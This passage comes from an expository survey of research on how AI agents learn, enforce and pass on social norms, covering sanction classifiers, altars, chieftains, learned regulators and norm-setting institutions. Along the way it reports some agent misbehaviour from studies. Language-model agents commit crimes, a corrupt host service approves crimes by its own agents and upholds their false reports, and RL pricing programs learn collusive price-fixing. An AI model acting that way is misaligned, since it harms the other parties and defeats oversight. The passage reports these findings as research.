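The classifiers learned quickly in trial runs, where their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on punished and unpunished cases) passed 90%. Always predicting "no punishment" would score 50%. Since the classifier sees only one image, Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that the early norms were simple. A norm might be to zap agents of a certain colour, or to zap anyone who might compete for a visible berry, in which case the group would have turned ordinary rivalry into a norm.

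Groups using the Classifier Norm Model did better than the comparison groups in both games. In the berry field, the most common colour made up more than half of all berries on average, and the group's total reward was higher. In Clean Up, the agents concentrated more on one kind of pollution and earned significantly more. These totals include the losses from being punished but leave out the extra reward for punishing, so the agents did collect more food.

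Results varied widely between runs. If one colour covers half the field and the other two share the rest, the field produces about 0.14 berries per step, hardly more than an even mixture does. If one colour covers 90%, the field produces 0.30. So most of the gain in the average probably came from the runs in which the group nearly settled on a single colour.

The improvement did not come from less punishment, since the number of zaps showed no observable difference in the berry field and rose in Clean Up. The size of the extra reward may explain why the games differed. In Clean Up, α was 1 and β was 2, so punishing an offender was worth as much as eating an apple. In the berry field, α was 0.2 and β was 0.4. With a large α, an agent benefits from having offenders to punish, even if the group would do better without them.

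The Classifier Norm Model changed whom the agents punished. For each run of the berry game, Vinitsky and colleagues calculated how likely agents of each colour were to get zapped, then compared agents planting the dominant colour with free riders and with agents planting the second most common colour. The model increased the extra risk of being zapped that came with deviating from the dominant colour. A free rider could therefore learn that planting the dominant colour would bring fewer zaps, and an agent already planting it had a reason not to switch.

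Most groups settled within the first 100 million steps and changed little afterwards. One later went back to complete free riding, and a few slightly changed what they planted.

### When the norm favours the wrong crop

Some groups settled on blue, the colour that no agent preferred. If agents happen to plant a lot of blue early on and punish free riders, the classifiers learn to approve of planting blue. An agent that then starts planting red risks punishment, even from other agents that like red berries.

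By the estimates above, a group that settles on blue earns nearly twice the reward it would from an evenly mixed field, but only two-thirds of what it would earn from red or green. So a group that earns more total reward than the comparison groups hasn't necessarily found a good norm. The blue fields drifted slightly in later training, perhaps because no agent preferred them.

A model by Yaman, Leibo and colleagues (2022), in *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning*, shows what happens when something does select for useful norms. Each agent learns which role pays best, for example farmer, hunter or soldier. A table then determines how much agents in each role reward or punish agents in every other role. The agents cannot choose whether to sanction, because the group's table decides for them. From time to time, the program makes a random change to the table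 and keeps it only if it improves

average reward − λ · number of rules

where λ is the penalty for each additional rule. The norms that emerged took from agents in well-paid roles and gave to those in roles that the group needed but that paid badly. These groups earned more than groups of selfish or altruistic agents.

Yaman and colleagues get useful norms because their program tests each change against the group's average reward. Agents using the Classifier Norm Model have no such test, and their task is harder because they must learn whom to punish as well as how to behave. A designer could combine the two approaches by letting agents learn norms from sanctions, then comparing how well different groups do. But this requires several groups, and measuring their success may mean sharing the reward information that public sanctions were supposed to replace.

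### Which parts of the model matter

Vinitsky and colleagues changed one part of the model at a time and ran each version ten times in Clean Up. They did not repeat these tests in the berry field.

| Change | Effect on the group's total reward |
|---|---|
| The classifier never stops learning | Rises sharply at first, then collapses |
| Agents learn only from sanctions they observe themselves | Better than the comparison groups, worse than the full model |
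| α and β are both 0.9 | Slightly worse than the full model, still better than the comparison groups |

The test with private sanctions is the closest to everyday life, where nobody sees every reaction in the group. Vinitsky and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the smaller number of examples, which makes the norm harder to learn and each agent's idea of it less accurate. Private sanctions still helped, which is encouraging for groups that have no shared database.

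Setting both parts of the extra reward to 0.9 makes enforcing the norm worth slightly less than an apple. An agent can then gain by attacking a rival in violation of the group's norm if the attack wins it one more apple. The model still worked, so it doesn't need a penalty large enough to rule out selfish attacks. But the test changed both the size of the extra reward and the ratio between its parts, which had been 1 to 2, so it can't show which change caused the slight drop.

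### Why the classifier has to stop learning

In the full model, the classifier stops learning after 100 million steps in the berry field and 50 million in Clean Up. Without this freeze, groups learned to cooperate and then lost the ability. Vinitsky and colleagues offer two possible explanations but could not establish the cause.

The first is that agents stop free riding faster than they stop zapping at random. Once nearly everyone cooperates, most of the remaining punishments hit cooperators, and the classifier learns to recommend punishing them. Weighting punished and unpunished cases equally makes this more likely. If every agent cleans red pollution and nothing else separates the punished cases from the unpunished ones, the best prediction is 0.5, which is exactly the threshold at which punishing earns a reward. A small random fluctuation could then be enough to make agents start punishing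 cooperators.

The second is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses something it has learned because new training data no longer includes it. When free riding disappears, the classifier no longer receives examples of the group punishing it. The classifier may gradually lose the ability to predict how the group reacts to free riders, and free riding can then return unpunished. The park observer of Savarimuthu and colleagues had a similar weakness, because it dropped norms when it stopped seeing sanctions.

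Freezing avoids both problems, but only by preventing the agent from learning a new norm. Agents can still change how often they punish and how well they comply, but not what they consider punishable. If blue berries became poisonous after the freeze, agents in a blue group would still earn a reward for punishing anyone who planted red. An agent that moved to another group would still enforce its old group's norm there.

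The designer also has to decide when to freeze the classifier. Vinitsky and colleagues first ran the model without a freeze and used the point when accuracy passed 90% to set the freezing time. For Clean Up they tried two freezing times and kept the earlier one. An agent in a real group can't do a trial run first. It could perhaps freeze its classifier while the predictions remain accurate and resume learning when the group starts to punish different things. It could then follow a deliberate change in the norm, although it might mistake a burst of random punishment for such a change.

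Agents could also store examples of past sanctions separately from the network that learns from them. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) describes agents based on language models that keep rules and experiences in long-term memory and recall them when relevant. Such an agent could remember a rule that nobody had broken for years, but it would still need a way to find out if the rule had lapsed.

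### Recognising a sanction

The agents in both games know from the start that a zap expresses disapproval. In human groups, people also have to learn which signals count as sanctions, because whether a gesture expresses approval or disapproval is itself a convention. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) treats learning these signals as part of the same problem as learning norms. It defines a sanction by its effect on anyone who learns of it. An agent that remembers seeing someone disapprove of an act becomes less likely to perform that act.

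This definition also covers sanctions that never reach their target. If someone complains to a friend about the prime minister's behaviour, the prime minister is unaffected, but the friend learns what people expect of a prime minister. The theory applies to agents that choose actions by predicting what someone like them would do in the situation, so remembering a single complaint can affect an agent's next choice without any reward. The claim that newcomers will adopt a group's norms in this way is a conjecture within the theory.

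Language models recognise some sanctions less reliably than others. In *SCENE*, Jacniacki and Bilski (2026) put six models into simulated group chats where the other members followed a hidden norm. The models corrected themselves after 80.4% of direct callouts but only 61.4% of mocking replies. Jacniacki and Bilski suggest that the models more often failed to recognise irony as criticism. In a public record like that of the Classifier Norm Model, each missed sanction would count as approval.

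The classifier can only learn norms that it can judge from a single image, so it depends on colours that show what each agent has been doing. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest using short video clips instead, which would let it learn norms about sequences of actions. The colours can also affect how agents behave. In an early version of the berry game, agents turned grey whenever they ate, even if the field was already nearly all one colour and needed little planting. They learned to recolour berries rapidly so that others would not mistake them for free riders. The researchers changed the rule so that agents in such a field usually keep their colour when they eat.

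### Agents with other designs

Every agent in the main experiments has the same motive to punish in line with the group. Vinitsky and colleagues did not test groups in which only some agents have this motive, although independently built agents would probably form such groups. Agents without the motive could benefit from others' enforcement without contributing, and their inaction would appear in the record as approval.

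Sanctions also work only if the agents that receive them have a reason to avoid them. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society in which one language-model agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept committing crimes. Its instructions were to create conflict, and it treated being reported as more conflict. A zap changes the behaviour of an agent trained to maximise reward because it lowers that reward, but a language-model agent acting on written instructions may understand a sanction and still have no reason to avoid the next one.

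No replication of the Classifier Norm Model appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. Its experiments also do not show how a newcomer would fare, because all the agents start untrained and create the norm together over hundreds of millions of steps. Li and colleagues tested language-model newcomers, which had 200 steps to learn an existing norm. The newcomers' beliefs about the norm improved more after sanctions on their own behaviour than after sanctions on others, so they made limited use of the public evidence on which the Classifier Norm Model relies.

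## Learning which public authority a group obeys

A newcomer that learns from sanctions must work out each rule from separate incidents. Many groups make this easier by letting a person, body or sign declare what is allowed. A care home might have a manager who decides when people can change the television channel, or a printed list of rules by the door. A newcomer that reads the list learns every rule on it at once, including rules nobody has broken for years.

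But the list matters only if staff and residents act on it. *Guardrails Between Agents* describes an earlier simulation called Emergence World, in which towns of language-model agents had a constitution, a police station and a tool for reporting crimes. The reports had no effect, and nobody punished any crime. In the town that ran on a Grok model, all ten agents were dead within four days. Towns with the same constitution but different models had very different outcomes, including stable government by discussion, so the written rules did not determine what happened.

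A newcomer therefore has to find out which authority's rules the group enforces. This can take much less evidence than learning the rules one by one. Suppose a town has 50 rules and four people who each claim the right to declare them. A newcomer learning rule by rule might need to see a sanction for each of the 50. If it assumes that the town follows one of the four, it only needs to see a few sanctions for acts they disagree about, and can then ask the one the town follows about everything else. When that person changes a rule, the newcomer can adapt before anyone gets punished.

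### An altar in the berry field

*Altared Environments* (Trivedi, Chandak and colleagues, 2024) adds a public rule to Vinitsky and colleagues' berry field, where a group does best by planting a single colour. A three-by-three patch of cells in the middle of the field, called the "altar", displays the colour that everyone should plant. Each agent has a memory slot that is empty until the agent steps on the altar, and then stores the colour it saw there.

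The experiment compared three conditions. A zapped agent lost 10 in all of them, but the effect on the agent that fired differed:

| Condition | Visible rule | Reward for zapping a red planter | Reward for zapping anyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free sanctioning | none | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden rule | none | −10 | +10 |
| Altar | plant red | −10 | +10 |

A correct zap gave as much reward as ten ordinary berries, so agents had a strong incentive to enforce the rule. At first they could gain from zapping without knowing the rule. If equal numbers of agents plant red, green and blue, a random zap is correct two times out of three and earns an average reward of 3.3. Once more than half the agents plant red, random zapping loses reward on average, and only agents that can recognise offenders still gain from zapping.

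With free sanctioning, no colour became dominant. In the other two conditions, more than 95% of the berries were red halfway through an episode. The altar groups had fewer free riders than the hidden-rule groups and earned more throughout training, even though the comparison left out the rewards for zapping. Incorrect zaps became rarer in both conditions, but correct zaps increased only in the altar groups, while agents with the hidden rule largely stopped zapping. Perhaps many of them had never learned to recognise offenders, in which case stopping was their best choice once most agents were planting red.

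The experiment does not show whether the agents learned to read the altar. The altar always displayed red, so the rule "zap anyone who isn't red" worked as well as "zap anyone who doesn't match the altar". Switching the display to green would distinguish the two rules. Trivedi and colleagues expect agents that can read altars to adapt quickly to new ones, but they left changing and conflicting altars to future research. The agents also had no incentive to reject the altar's authority, because the program rewarded them for enforcing the colour it displayed.

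### Choosing between chieftains

In *Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, 2024), a newcomer has reason to doubt whether a group obeys a given authority. The environment, Normative Orchards, is a village where agents can harvest up to five kinds of fruit. At the start of each round, one or more chieftains announce which fruit everyone should pick. The other villagers follow a fixed program and criticise anyone who picks the wrong fruit. The newcomer runs on the language model GPT-4, and its only instruction on arrival is to "be a good citizen".

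A chieftain is authoritative if the villagers base both their harvesting and their criticism on that chieftain's announcements. In game theory, a public signal can create a *correlated equilibrium*, in which each agent does best by following the signal as long as the others do. Any of the chieftains could provide such a signal, so the newcomer has to identify the authoritative one by observing whose announcements the villagers enforce, rather than by judging whose are best.

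The normative module helps it do this in five steps:

1. The language model suggests possible actions, such as picking apples.
2. The module asks the model whether the community would criticise each action, given what the newcomer has seen and heard.
3. It asks whether each chieftain would criticise the action.
4. It gives more weight to chieftains whose verdicts match the community's.
5. It chooses an action that the weighted verdicts predict will avoid criticism.

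The weighting uses the Weighted Majority Algorithm, an established method. In a common version, each adviser starts with a weight of 1 and loses half its weight with every mistake, and the learner follows the side with the greater total. Suppose one chieftain calls for apples and two call for plums, but the villagers criticise anyone who picks plums. The plum side starts ahead by 2 to 1. After one round the sides are level, and after two the apple side leads by 1 to 0.5.

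With eight advisers, one of whom is never wrong, this version makes at most seven mistakes. That guarantee assumes the learner finds out the right answer after every round, but the module relies on the language model's judgement of what the community would criticise, which can be wrong. Villagers' remarks can also be misleading. In a sample conversation from Sarkar and colleagues, one agent complains that many are rushing to harvest apples, and then all four agents pick bananas.

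In one experiment, the only chieftain called for apples, but the villagers picked something else and criticised anyone who picked apples. The newcomer often picked apples when only one villager was present, especially when there were more fruits to choose from. Sarkar and colleagues consider this reasonable, since the newcomer had only one villager's behaviour to weigh against the chieftain's instruction. It almost never picked apples when there were five villagers. A newcomer without the module kept picking many apples despite the criticism.

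In another experiment with several chieftains, the villagers all followed the one who called for apples. The newcomer with the module picked apples at least 90% of the time in every setting. Without the module, it often failed to settle on apples, particularly when few villagers could criticise it.

The module helped the newcomer fit in, but Sarkar and colleagues ran each setting only three times. The villagers also never disagreed, so a newcomer that ignored the chieftains and copied its neighbours could have scored well too. This is realistic because the language-model agents in *Reading the Room* copied irrelevant habits along with enforced rules. A better test would have the authoritative chieftain switch from apples to oranges. A newcomer that had identified the authority would switch immediately, one round before a newcomer that copied its neighbours.

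The experiments also measured agreement with the village rather than the size of the harvest. The agents' instructions said that the village does better if everyone picks the same fruit, but nothing in the environment made this true.

### Regulators that learn to set norms

The altar and the chieftains announced rules that the researchers had chosen. In *Exploring the effects of punishment severity and norm update frequency* (2025), Cheang, José and Sichman let a learning agent, the regulator, choose the rules instead. In their *norm-enhanced Markov game*, players can see the current rule and pay a fine if they break it. Unlike agents in a norm-augmented Markov game, they don't form beliefs about the norm and have no internal violation costs.

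Five players take turns drawing on a shared resource, up to 1,500 units at a time. After each round of five turns, the resource grows by

0.3 · R · (1 − R/50,000)

where R is the amount left. Growth is greatest when R is 25,000. It is then 3,750 units per round, or 750 per player. If every player takes the maximum from that point on, the resource runs out in the fifth round.

The regulator limits how much a player may take and sets a multiplier for the fines. Its inputs are how much of the resource is left and how regrowth compares with recent consumption, and its reward is the players' combined reward. Cheang and colleagues had it act every 50, 100, 200 or 500 turns in episodes of up to 1,000 turns, and ran each version ten times.

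Regulators that acted more often generally did better. When the regulator acted every 50 turns, total consumption reached about 600,000 units per episode, roughly 80% of what 200 rounds of maximum growth would supply. Consumption later fell by a third, which Cheang and colleagues attribute to unstable training. When the regulator acted every 500 turns, consumption never reached the level of groups regulated more often. Unrestrained players can empty the resource in 25 turns, so if a regulator sets the wrong limit, the resource may be gone before the regulator can act again.

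Heavier fines also helped. Groups with a fixed multiplier of 2 or 3 tended to settle at higher consumption than those with 0.5 or 1. Letting the regulator choose the multiplier did not work noticeably better than fixing it. But all five players shared one learned policy and the environment fined violations automatically, so the group was unusually easy to govern.

*Learning social norms of cooperation under limited observability* (Pires, Chiva Gil and Santos, 2026) studies a regulator that knows less and cannot fine anyone. It can only choose how 100 simulated agents judge each other. In each interaction, a donor can give up 1 point so that a recipient gains 10. The others then rate the donor as good or bad. Some agents always help, some never help, and "discriminators" help only recipients with a good reputation.

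A norm in this model specifies the donor's new reputation in four cases: helping a good recipient, refusing a good one, helping a bad one and refusing a bad one. This gives 16 possible norms. Under *Image Score*, helping is always good and refusing is always bad. Under *Stern Judging*, a donor earns a good reputation by helping good recipients and refusing bad ones.

The regulator sees a sample of between 1 and 1,000 interactions, picks a norm, and gets a higher reward when more agents cooperate. Its task is hard because it cannot see which strategy each agent uses, and a discriminator and an agent that always helps behave identically towards a good recipient. With 100 agents and three strategies, there are 5,151 possible mixtures.

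A regulator that saw only one interaction at a time did about as well as one that picked norms at random. Regulators that saw more interactions could usually lead more of the starting populations to cooperate. But even with many observations, they did worse than a regulator that kept Image Score or Stern Judging throughout. A learning regulator might be worth having if the benefits of cooperation changed over time, but in this model they stay the same.

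When a population consisted mostly of agents that always helped and agents that never did, it ended in defection whichever norm the regulator chose. This makes sense because hardly any agents there act on reputations, so changing how agents earn them has little effect, and the regulator has the same problem as the Emergence World constitution.

The most successful regulators also trained on several copies of the population at once, which is impossible in a real society. Pires and colleagues acknowledge that training on a single population that never resets is closer to many practical uses. In that setting, the regulator could get stuck among defectors and forget what it had learned about other populations.

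Outdated information causes further problems. In *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a regulator tries to limit the share of "radical" agents using reports that arrive late. When the agents could learn, 36% of runs were stable with a fixed regulator and 40% with a learning one, a difference of two runs out of 50. With the learning regulator, the share of runs in which radicalisation got out of control was 20% rather than 32%, but more runs swung back and forth.

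### Competent agents and readable institutions

Trivedi and colleagues argue that developers cannot build all of a society's norms into an AI system, because people cannot write them all down, disagree about them and keep changing them. They also argue that developers lack the legitimacy to choose norms for everyone else. They therefore want agents to have normative competence, so that the agents can learn the norms wherever they work.

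By 2026 this argument had grown into a two-part research agenda on competent agents and institutions they can consult. Suppose an AI agent chooses suppliers for a large retailer, and a local politician urges it to drop a supplier who opposed the politician's re-election. The retailer's instructions cover price, quality and delivery, but not requests like this. A competent agent would try to predict how the community would judge each choice. Its prediction would be more reliable if it could ask a recognised body, such as one the retailers' trade association had set up.

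The agenda calls such bodies *model specification institutions*. Citizens' assemblies, expert panels or juries would write the standards and judge example cases. Developers could train agents on those examples, and agents could send in new questions while they work. Communities, rather than AI companies, would choose the members through their own democratic procedures.

The agenda also defines competence mathematically for a newcomer that doesn't know which acts the group forbids, how members respond to violations or how they normally behave. The newcomer is *ε-competent* if, across the range of groups it might join, it earns within ε of what an agent that already knew all this would earn. If the only way to discover a rule is to break it, ε cannot be zero. For example, a newcomer that discovers three rules by paying a fine of 10 for each earns 30 less than an agent that already knew them.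 If it can consult an institution about the rules for free, it avoids that loss.

*Sanction regret* measures compliance separately. It counts how many more punishable acts the agent commits than it would in the group's equilibrium, whether or not anyone punishes them. An agent that breaks rules only in private can therefore score well on competence but badly on sanction regret, and better institutions would not change this.

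There is good evidence that telling a model the norm helps the model follow it. In tests by Li and colleagues, the model GPT-5.6 Sol completed its task while following the norm in 44.0% of cases when it had to infer the norm, and in 90.7% when it was told. But the researchers supplied the statement, and it was always true.

There is much less evidence that agents can find a trustworthy source by themselves. It comes mainly from Normative Orchards, where a few scripted villagers agreed about everything. None of the experiments with altars, chieftains or regulators combines rival authorities with changing rules, and none includes people. These experiments make the agenda plausible but are far too small to show that it would work for a retailer with thousands of suppliers.

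### Who controls the institution

An agent can learn which authority is in force without learning whether that authority deserves obedience. *Guardrails Between Agents* shows how much this can matter in an experiment with agents from three organisations, one of which ran the central service that checked actions and judged reports of crime. There were no crimes when that organisation was honest. When it cheated, it let through 71 crimes by its own agents, rejected all 42 complaints against them, and upheld all 55 of its false reports against innocent agents.

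The other agents kept filing reports that had no effect, and none proposed removing the cheating organisation's agents, although the rules allowed it. The normative module would probably not have protected them either, because it follows whichever authority best predicts punishment, and a corrupt host that controls punishment can predict it perfectly.

In Hadfield and Weingast's theory, an authority without its own police depends on ordinary members to enforce its decisions, so members can weaken a bad authority by refusing. A population of agents that enforced whatever rules were already in place would remove that check, which is a serious problem for the agenda. Sarkar and colleagues recognise the related danger that agents which learn about institutions could learn to manipulate them for antisocial purposes.

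The remedy in *Guardrails Between Agents* is a shared record that every organisation checks for itself. With this record, the same attempts to cheat led to no crimes and no false convictions in ten runs. Two of the three researchers had designed the underlying protocol, although the team registered its plans in advance and published its data. The agents also had no means of attacking the protocol. Somebody still has to write the rule, because even a secure record only ensures that everyone applies the same one.

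Agents could write their group's laws themselves. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), language-model agents that share a fishery discuss possible laws, write them as short computer programs and vote on them. Self-government raised the proportion of communities that survived intact by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful, but brought no such advantage when fish were so scarce that not everyone could live. How readily the agents sacrificed a peer or themselves also depended on a single sentence in the researchers' framing of the situation, so whoever writes the agents' instructions keeps some control even when the agents make the laws.

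## How shared norms arise, persist and go wrong

Most of the groups described so far enforced norms that researchers had supplied. Groups can also develop their own norms, as the berry-planting agents in Vinitsky and colleagues' study did when they began to punish agents that planted the wrong colour. But agents can behave alike for reasons other than norms, so an observer first needs a way to tell whether a norm explains their behaviour.

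### Three tests for a norm

Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, propose three tests that require no knowledge of how the agents work inside:

- *Regularity*: the members' behaviour becomes more alike.
- *Social maintenance*: the regularity disappears if the researcher removes the members' means of rewarding or punishing each other.
- *Multiple outcomes*: if the researcher runs the system many times under similar conditions, different runs settle on different behaviour.

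If all the animals in a dry region drink at one waterhole, their behaviour is regular, but it isn't a norm, because they would still drink there if none of them could affect the others. Regular behaviour that continues after a group's members can no longer affect one another can still be a norm if members' reactions established it earlier in the same group, because people keep following norms they have internalised.

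High-speed trading passes the first two tests but fails the test of having multiple possible outcomes. The firm that reacts fastest to a price change takes the profit, so each firm's speed affects what the others earn. A dedicated fibre-optic cable between Chicago and New York cut a signal's round trip from 16 to 13 milliseconds, and microwave links then cut it to 8.5. Firms in every market of this kind race towards the limit of current technology. A slower arrangement would not last, because the first firm to speed up would win and the others could not punish it.

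Learned price-fixing turns out differently. Calvano and colleagues had reinforcement-learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish undercutting with a temporary price war. Across 1,000 runs with identical settings, the prices they settled on varied. Anagnou and Salge attribute the contrast to sanctions. Because the programs can punish each other, several price levels are stable, much as Bicchieri's norm gives the prisoner's dilemma a second equilibrium.

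Requiring multiple outcomes is stricter than the usual idea of a norm. Suppose every group of orchard agents came to punish anyone who emptied a patch. The rule would fail the test because no group arrived at a different one, even though a newcomer would have to learn and obey it like any other norm. The test is good at identifying norms that could easily have been different, but it can miss a useful norm that every group discovers.

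Group size can also affect which norm a population adopts. In a naming game that Anagnou and Salge discuss, 24 language-model agents met in random pairs and each picked one of ten names. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each population agreed on a name, and the name varied between runs, so the agreement counts as a norm. A follow-up study gave agents two words to choose from and simulated much larger populations. Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. The threshold ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. This is probably because chance decides which word takes the lead in a small population but averages out in a large one, where even a slight shared preference determines the outcome.

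Language models also acquire regularities from their training data. In another experiment, models often gave up a correct answer when the prompt listed several other participants who had all given the same wrong one. These participants were only lines of text and could not react to the model, so nothing in the experiment maintained the conformity. Anagnou and Salge call this an emulated regularity, because the social pressure that produced it acted on the people who wrote the training text.

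### Norms that form without sanctions

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested whether agents could develop shared norms without any punishment. They put a cleaner, a farmer and an egalitarian in their orchard. All three learners initially assigned a low probability to every candidate norm, and they repeatedly sampled new sets of norms to try.

Suppose one agent happens to draw the rule "don't move while facing east" and follows it. The others assume that norms are shared, so they take its behaviour as evidence for the rule and become more likely to draw it themselves. When they do, their behaviour gives the first agent evidence for a rule it had only been trying out. This is similar to the bandwagon effect in the berry field, except that agents spread the norm by example instead of punishment.

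To see if the agents agreed, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan compared two averages of their beliefs. If two agents believe in a norm with probability 0.99 and the third with 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.66, but the geometric mean (the cube root of the product) is only 0.21, so it is high only when no agent has serious doubts. In the experiment, the ordinary average rose gradually and the geometric mean later rose sharply, so the agents did converge. But these curves cover only the five leading norms that ended above 0.95, so they show how agreement forms but not how often a candidate norm fails to catch on.

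Most of the norms that emerged were useless. The three most common each seem to have appeared in about eight of the 13 runs. One required egalitarians to clean the river when it was more than 30% polluted, which is helpful. The other two prohibited agents from moving when pollution passed 55% or 60%, like the false rule the lone newcomer inferred. The rule about facing east appeared in about six runs. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan blame the built-in violation costs and expect better norms to emerge if agents think strategically about which ones to follow.

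It is debatable whether these rules pass the test of social maintenance. An agent's behaviour changes how likely the others think it is that a rule exists, and so the penalty they expect for breaking it. But no agent objects when another breaks a rule, and an agent without a violation cost could ignore the rules without losing anything.

### Passing norms on to new members

A norm can outlast its first followers only if it passes to new members. To study this, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan ran the orchard with six agents of different ages, two in each role. At the start, three of them knew the five norms from the earlier experiments. When an agent reached the end of its lifespan, a newcomer with the same role but no knowledge of the norms replaced it.

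The prohibition on picking apples from sparse patches survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the obligations did not survive reliably even when they lived for 600. The group eventually forgot all the obligations. This surprised the researchers, because a single newcomer among experienced agents had learned most of the norms within 300 steps.

This is partly because newcomers see fewer examples of obligations. A prohibition applies to everyone, so a newcomer can learn it from all five other agents. The cleaner's duty applies only to cleaners, so a new cleaner can learn it from just one other agent, which acts on it only when the river is dirty.

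Sampling makes this worse, because it interrupts long jobs. Suppose a cleaner must draw the duty twice in a row to finish a job. A cleaner that is 90% sure of its duty finishes 81% of the time, but one that is 50% sure finishes 25% of the time. Compliance therefore falls faster than belief, and each unfinished job gives the next cleaner evidence that the duty doesn't exist. A prohibition doesn't have this problem, because an agent can comply with it in a single step.

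The prohibitions may have succeeded partly because these agents so readily believe in rules. In the earlier experiment the learner adopted about nine false norms along with four real ones, so a real prohibition had a good chance of being adopted. All the agents also had a penalty for violating norms in their utility functions. The experiment therefore shows that knowledge of a norm can pass from one generation to the next, but not that the norm would survive if newcomers knew it and didn't care about following it.

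### Why punishment can stabilise almost anything

Sanctions can make such newcomers comply, but they enforce bad rules just as well as good ones. In 1992 Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution, showed that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour in a group, even harmful behaviour.

Suppose a village expects everyone to repaint their front door each week. Painting lowers a villager's utility by 1, while not painting lowers it by 5 through fines and snubs, so each villager does better by painting. The village imposes the same penalty on people who fail to punish, so each villager also does better by joining in the punishment, as long as this lowers their utility by less than 5. These incentives don't depend on whether painting is useful, so the custom would survive if painting lowered utility by 4, or if the fumes made everyone slightly ill. When everyone complies,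 nobody has to punish anyone, so maintaining the threat takes the village very little effort.

The custom a group settles on depends largely on its history. Anagnou and Salge cite a survey of sharecropping in more than 300 Indian villages, where landowners and labourers divide the harvest. Almost everyone within a village divided it on the same terms, but the terms differed between villages with similar soil, rainfall and farm sizes.

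The argument's weak point is its assumption that people are willing to punish. Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out that punishing benefits the whole group, so people who comply but leave punishment to others can exploit those who punish. In the village, a rule about enforcing rules solves this problem. The political scientist Robert Axelrod called such rules metanorms.

Metanorms can also protect bad behaviour. In an experiment by Horiguchi and colleagues, language-model agents could cheat, punish cheats and punish those who let cheats off. When the agents' instructions made them very bold and vengeful, cheating became almost universal in two of ten runs, and the agents punished anyone who punished a cheat. According to Anagnou and Salge, the researchers attribute this to the other agents treating such punishment as a disruption of order.

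### Arbitrary norms as a sign that enforcement works

If punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour, that would help explain why groups have many arbitrary norms. These norms may also help the groups that have them. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) illustrates this with the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers and keep the arrows warm in smoke. On nine hunting trips they carried 402 arrows and used nine. The others mock the one man who makes very long arrows with bright feathers, and he doesn't socialise with the rest of the village. A robot that learned to make arrows by copying only the useful steps would also break the group's norms.

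Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that such rules show people whether their group still enforces its rules in general. In their model, members of a group meet in random pairs, and each meeting has four steps:

1. Chance determines whether an important or an arbitrary rule applies.
2. Members who are willing to punish violations signal this, at a cost of c.
3. Chance makes one member the potential victim and the other a bystander. An outsider then obeys the rule if the bystander is a punisher and breaks it otherwise.
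4. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the outsider obeys it and loses 1 when the outsider breaks it. If the rule is arbitrary, the victim gains and loses nothing.

Members can leave the group at any time for a payoff of zero. Ignoring the signalling cost, staying is better than leaving only if more than half of the members are punishers. Members don't know this share, so they estimate it from the bystanders they have seen. Meetings under arbitrary rules are in addition to the important meetings, so members get extra observations without waiting longer for the important ones.

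If signalling is free, more arbitrary rules are always better. In the proof, a member watches 1/√(1 − d) meetings before deciding whether to stay, where d is the share of meetings with an arbitrary rule. When d is 0.99, the member watches ten meetings, and the expected number involving an important rule is 0.1. When d is 0.9999, the member watches 100 meetings, and the expected number is 0.01. As d approaches 1, the member can find out almost exactly how many punishers there are while risking almost nothing.

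If each signal reduces a member's payoff by c, the benefit can disappear. Suppose 60% of members are punishers. A potential victim gains 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average under an important rule, and each member is the potential victim half the time, so an important meeting is worth 0.1 on average to each member. If nine meetings in ten involve arbitrary rules, a punisher sends ten signals for every important meeting, so membership is worthwhile only if c is below 0.01. This fits the simulations, in which groups with many arbitrary rules collapsed quickly at c = 0.02, while those with the fewest kept their members.

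The benefit of arbitrary rules appears when members become unsure about each other. In the stable groups, members began as if they had already seen 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers, so meeting one more non-punisher lowers their estimate of the share of punishers only from 0.60 to 0.59. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then simulated a loss of confidence by replacing these numbers with 1.2 and 0.8. The estimate is still 0.60, but a single non-punisher now lowers it to 0.40, so members may leave a good group after a little bad luck. When signalling took little effort and nine in ten meetings involved arbitrary rules, about 75% of groups survived this shock, keeping an average of 50 of their 100 members. Surviving groups with fewer arbitrary rules lost most of their members.

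Arbitrary rules also helped when the doubts were justified. When only 40% of members were punishers, members were worse off in the group than outside it, and groups with many arbitrary rules broke up much sooner.

This matters for a newcomer because a well-run group gives it few chances to see anyone enforce an important rule. Arbitrary, low-stakes rules, such as those about dress or greetings, give it more. But the model assumes that a member who enforces arbitrary rules also enforces important ones. In a group that is strict about dress and ignores theft, a newcomer that judged enforcement by the dress code would overestimate its safety.

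Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ask what happens when many machines join a human group and ignore its arbitrary rules, as self-driving cars might on a motorway. People might then have less evidence about whether others still uphold the important rules. The model doesn't settle this question, but it suggests that an agent should learn which rules are arbitrary, so that when it can't comply with everything, it breaks a dress rule rather than a safety rule.

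### The berry taboo

Members of that group already know how to punish, but the agents in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) had to learn it from scratch. They were trained in populations of 12, with eight playing in each 1,000-step episode. The agents collected 24 types of berry, and each berry was worth 4 points. One type was poisonous, and 100 steps after eating it, an agent began to get only 1 point per berry. By then it had usually eaten many other berries, so it was hard to work out which one had caused the drop.

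Agents could also fire a punishing beam, which took 20 points from the agent that fired and 35 from the target. The researchers compared three versions of the game:

- With no taboo, agents had to discover the poison for themselves.
- With one taboo, eating the poisonous berry changed an agent's colour in the eyes of the others. Anyone who punished a marked agent received 35 points, a net gain of 15.
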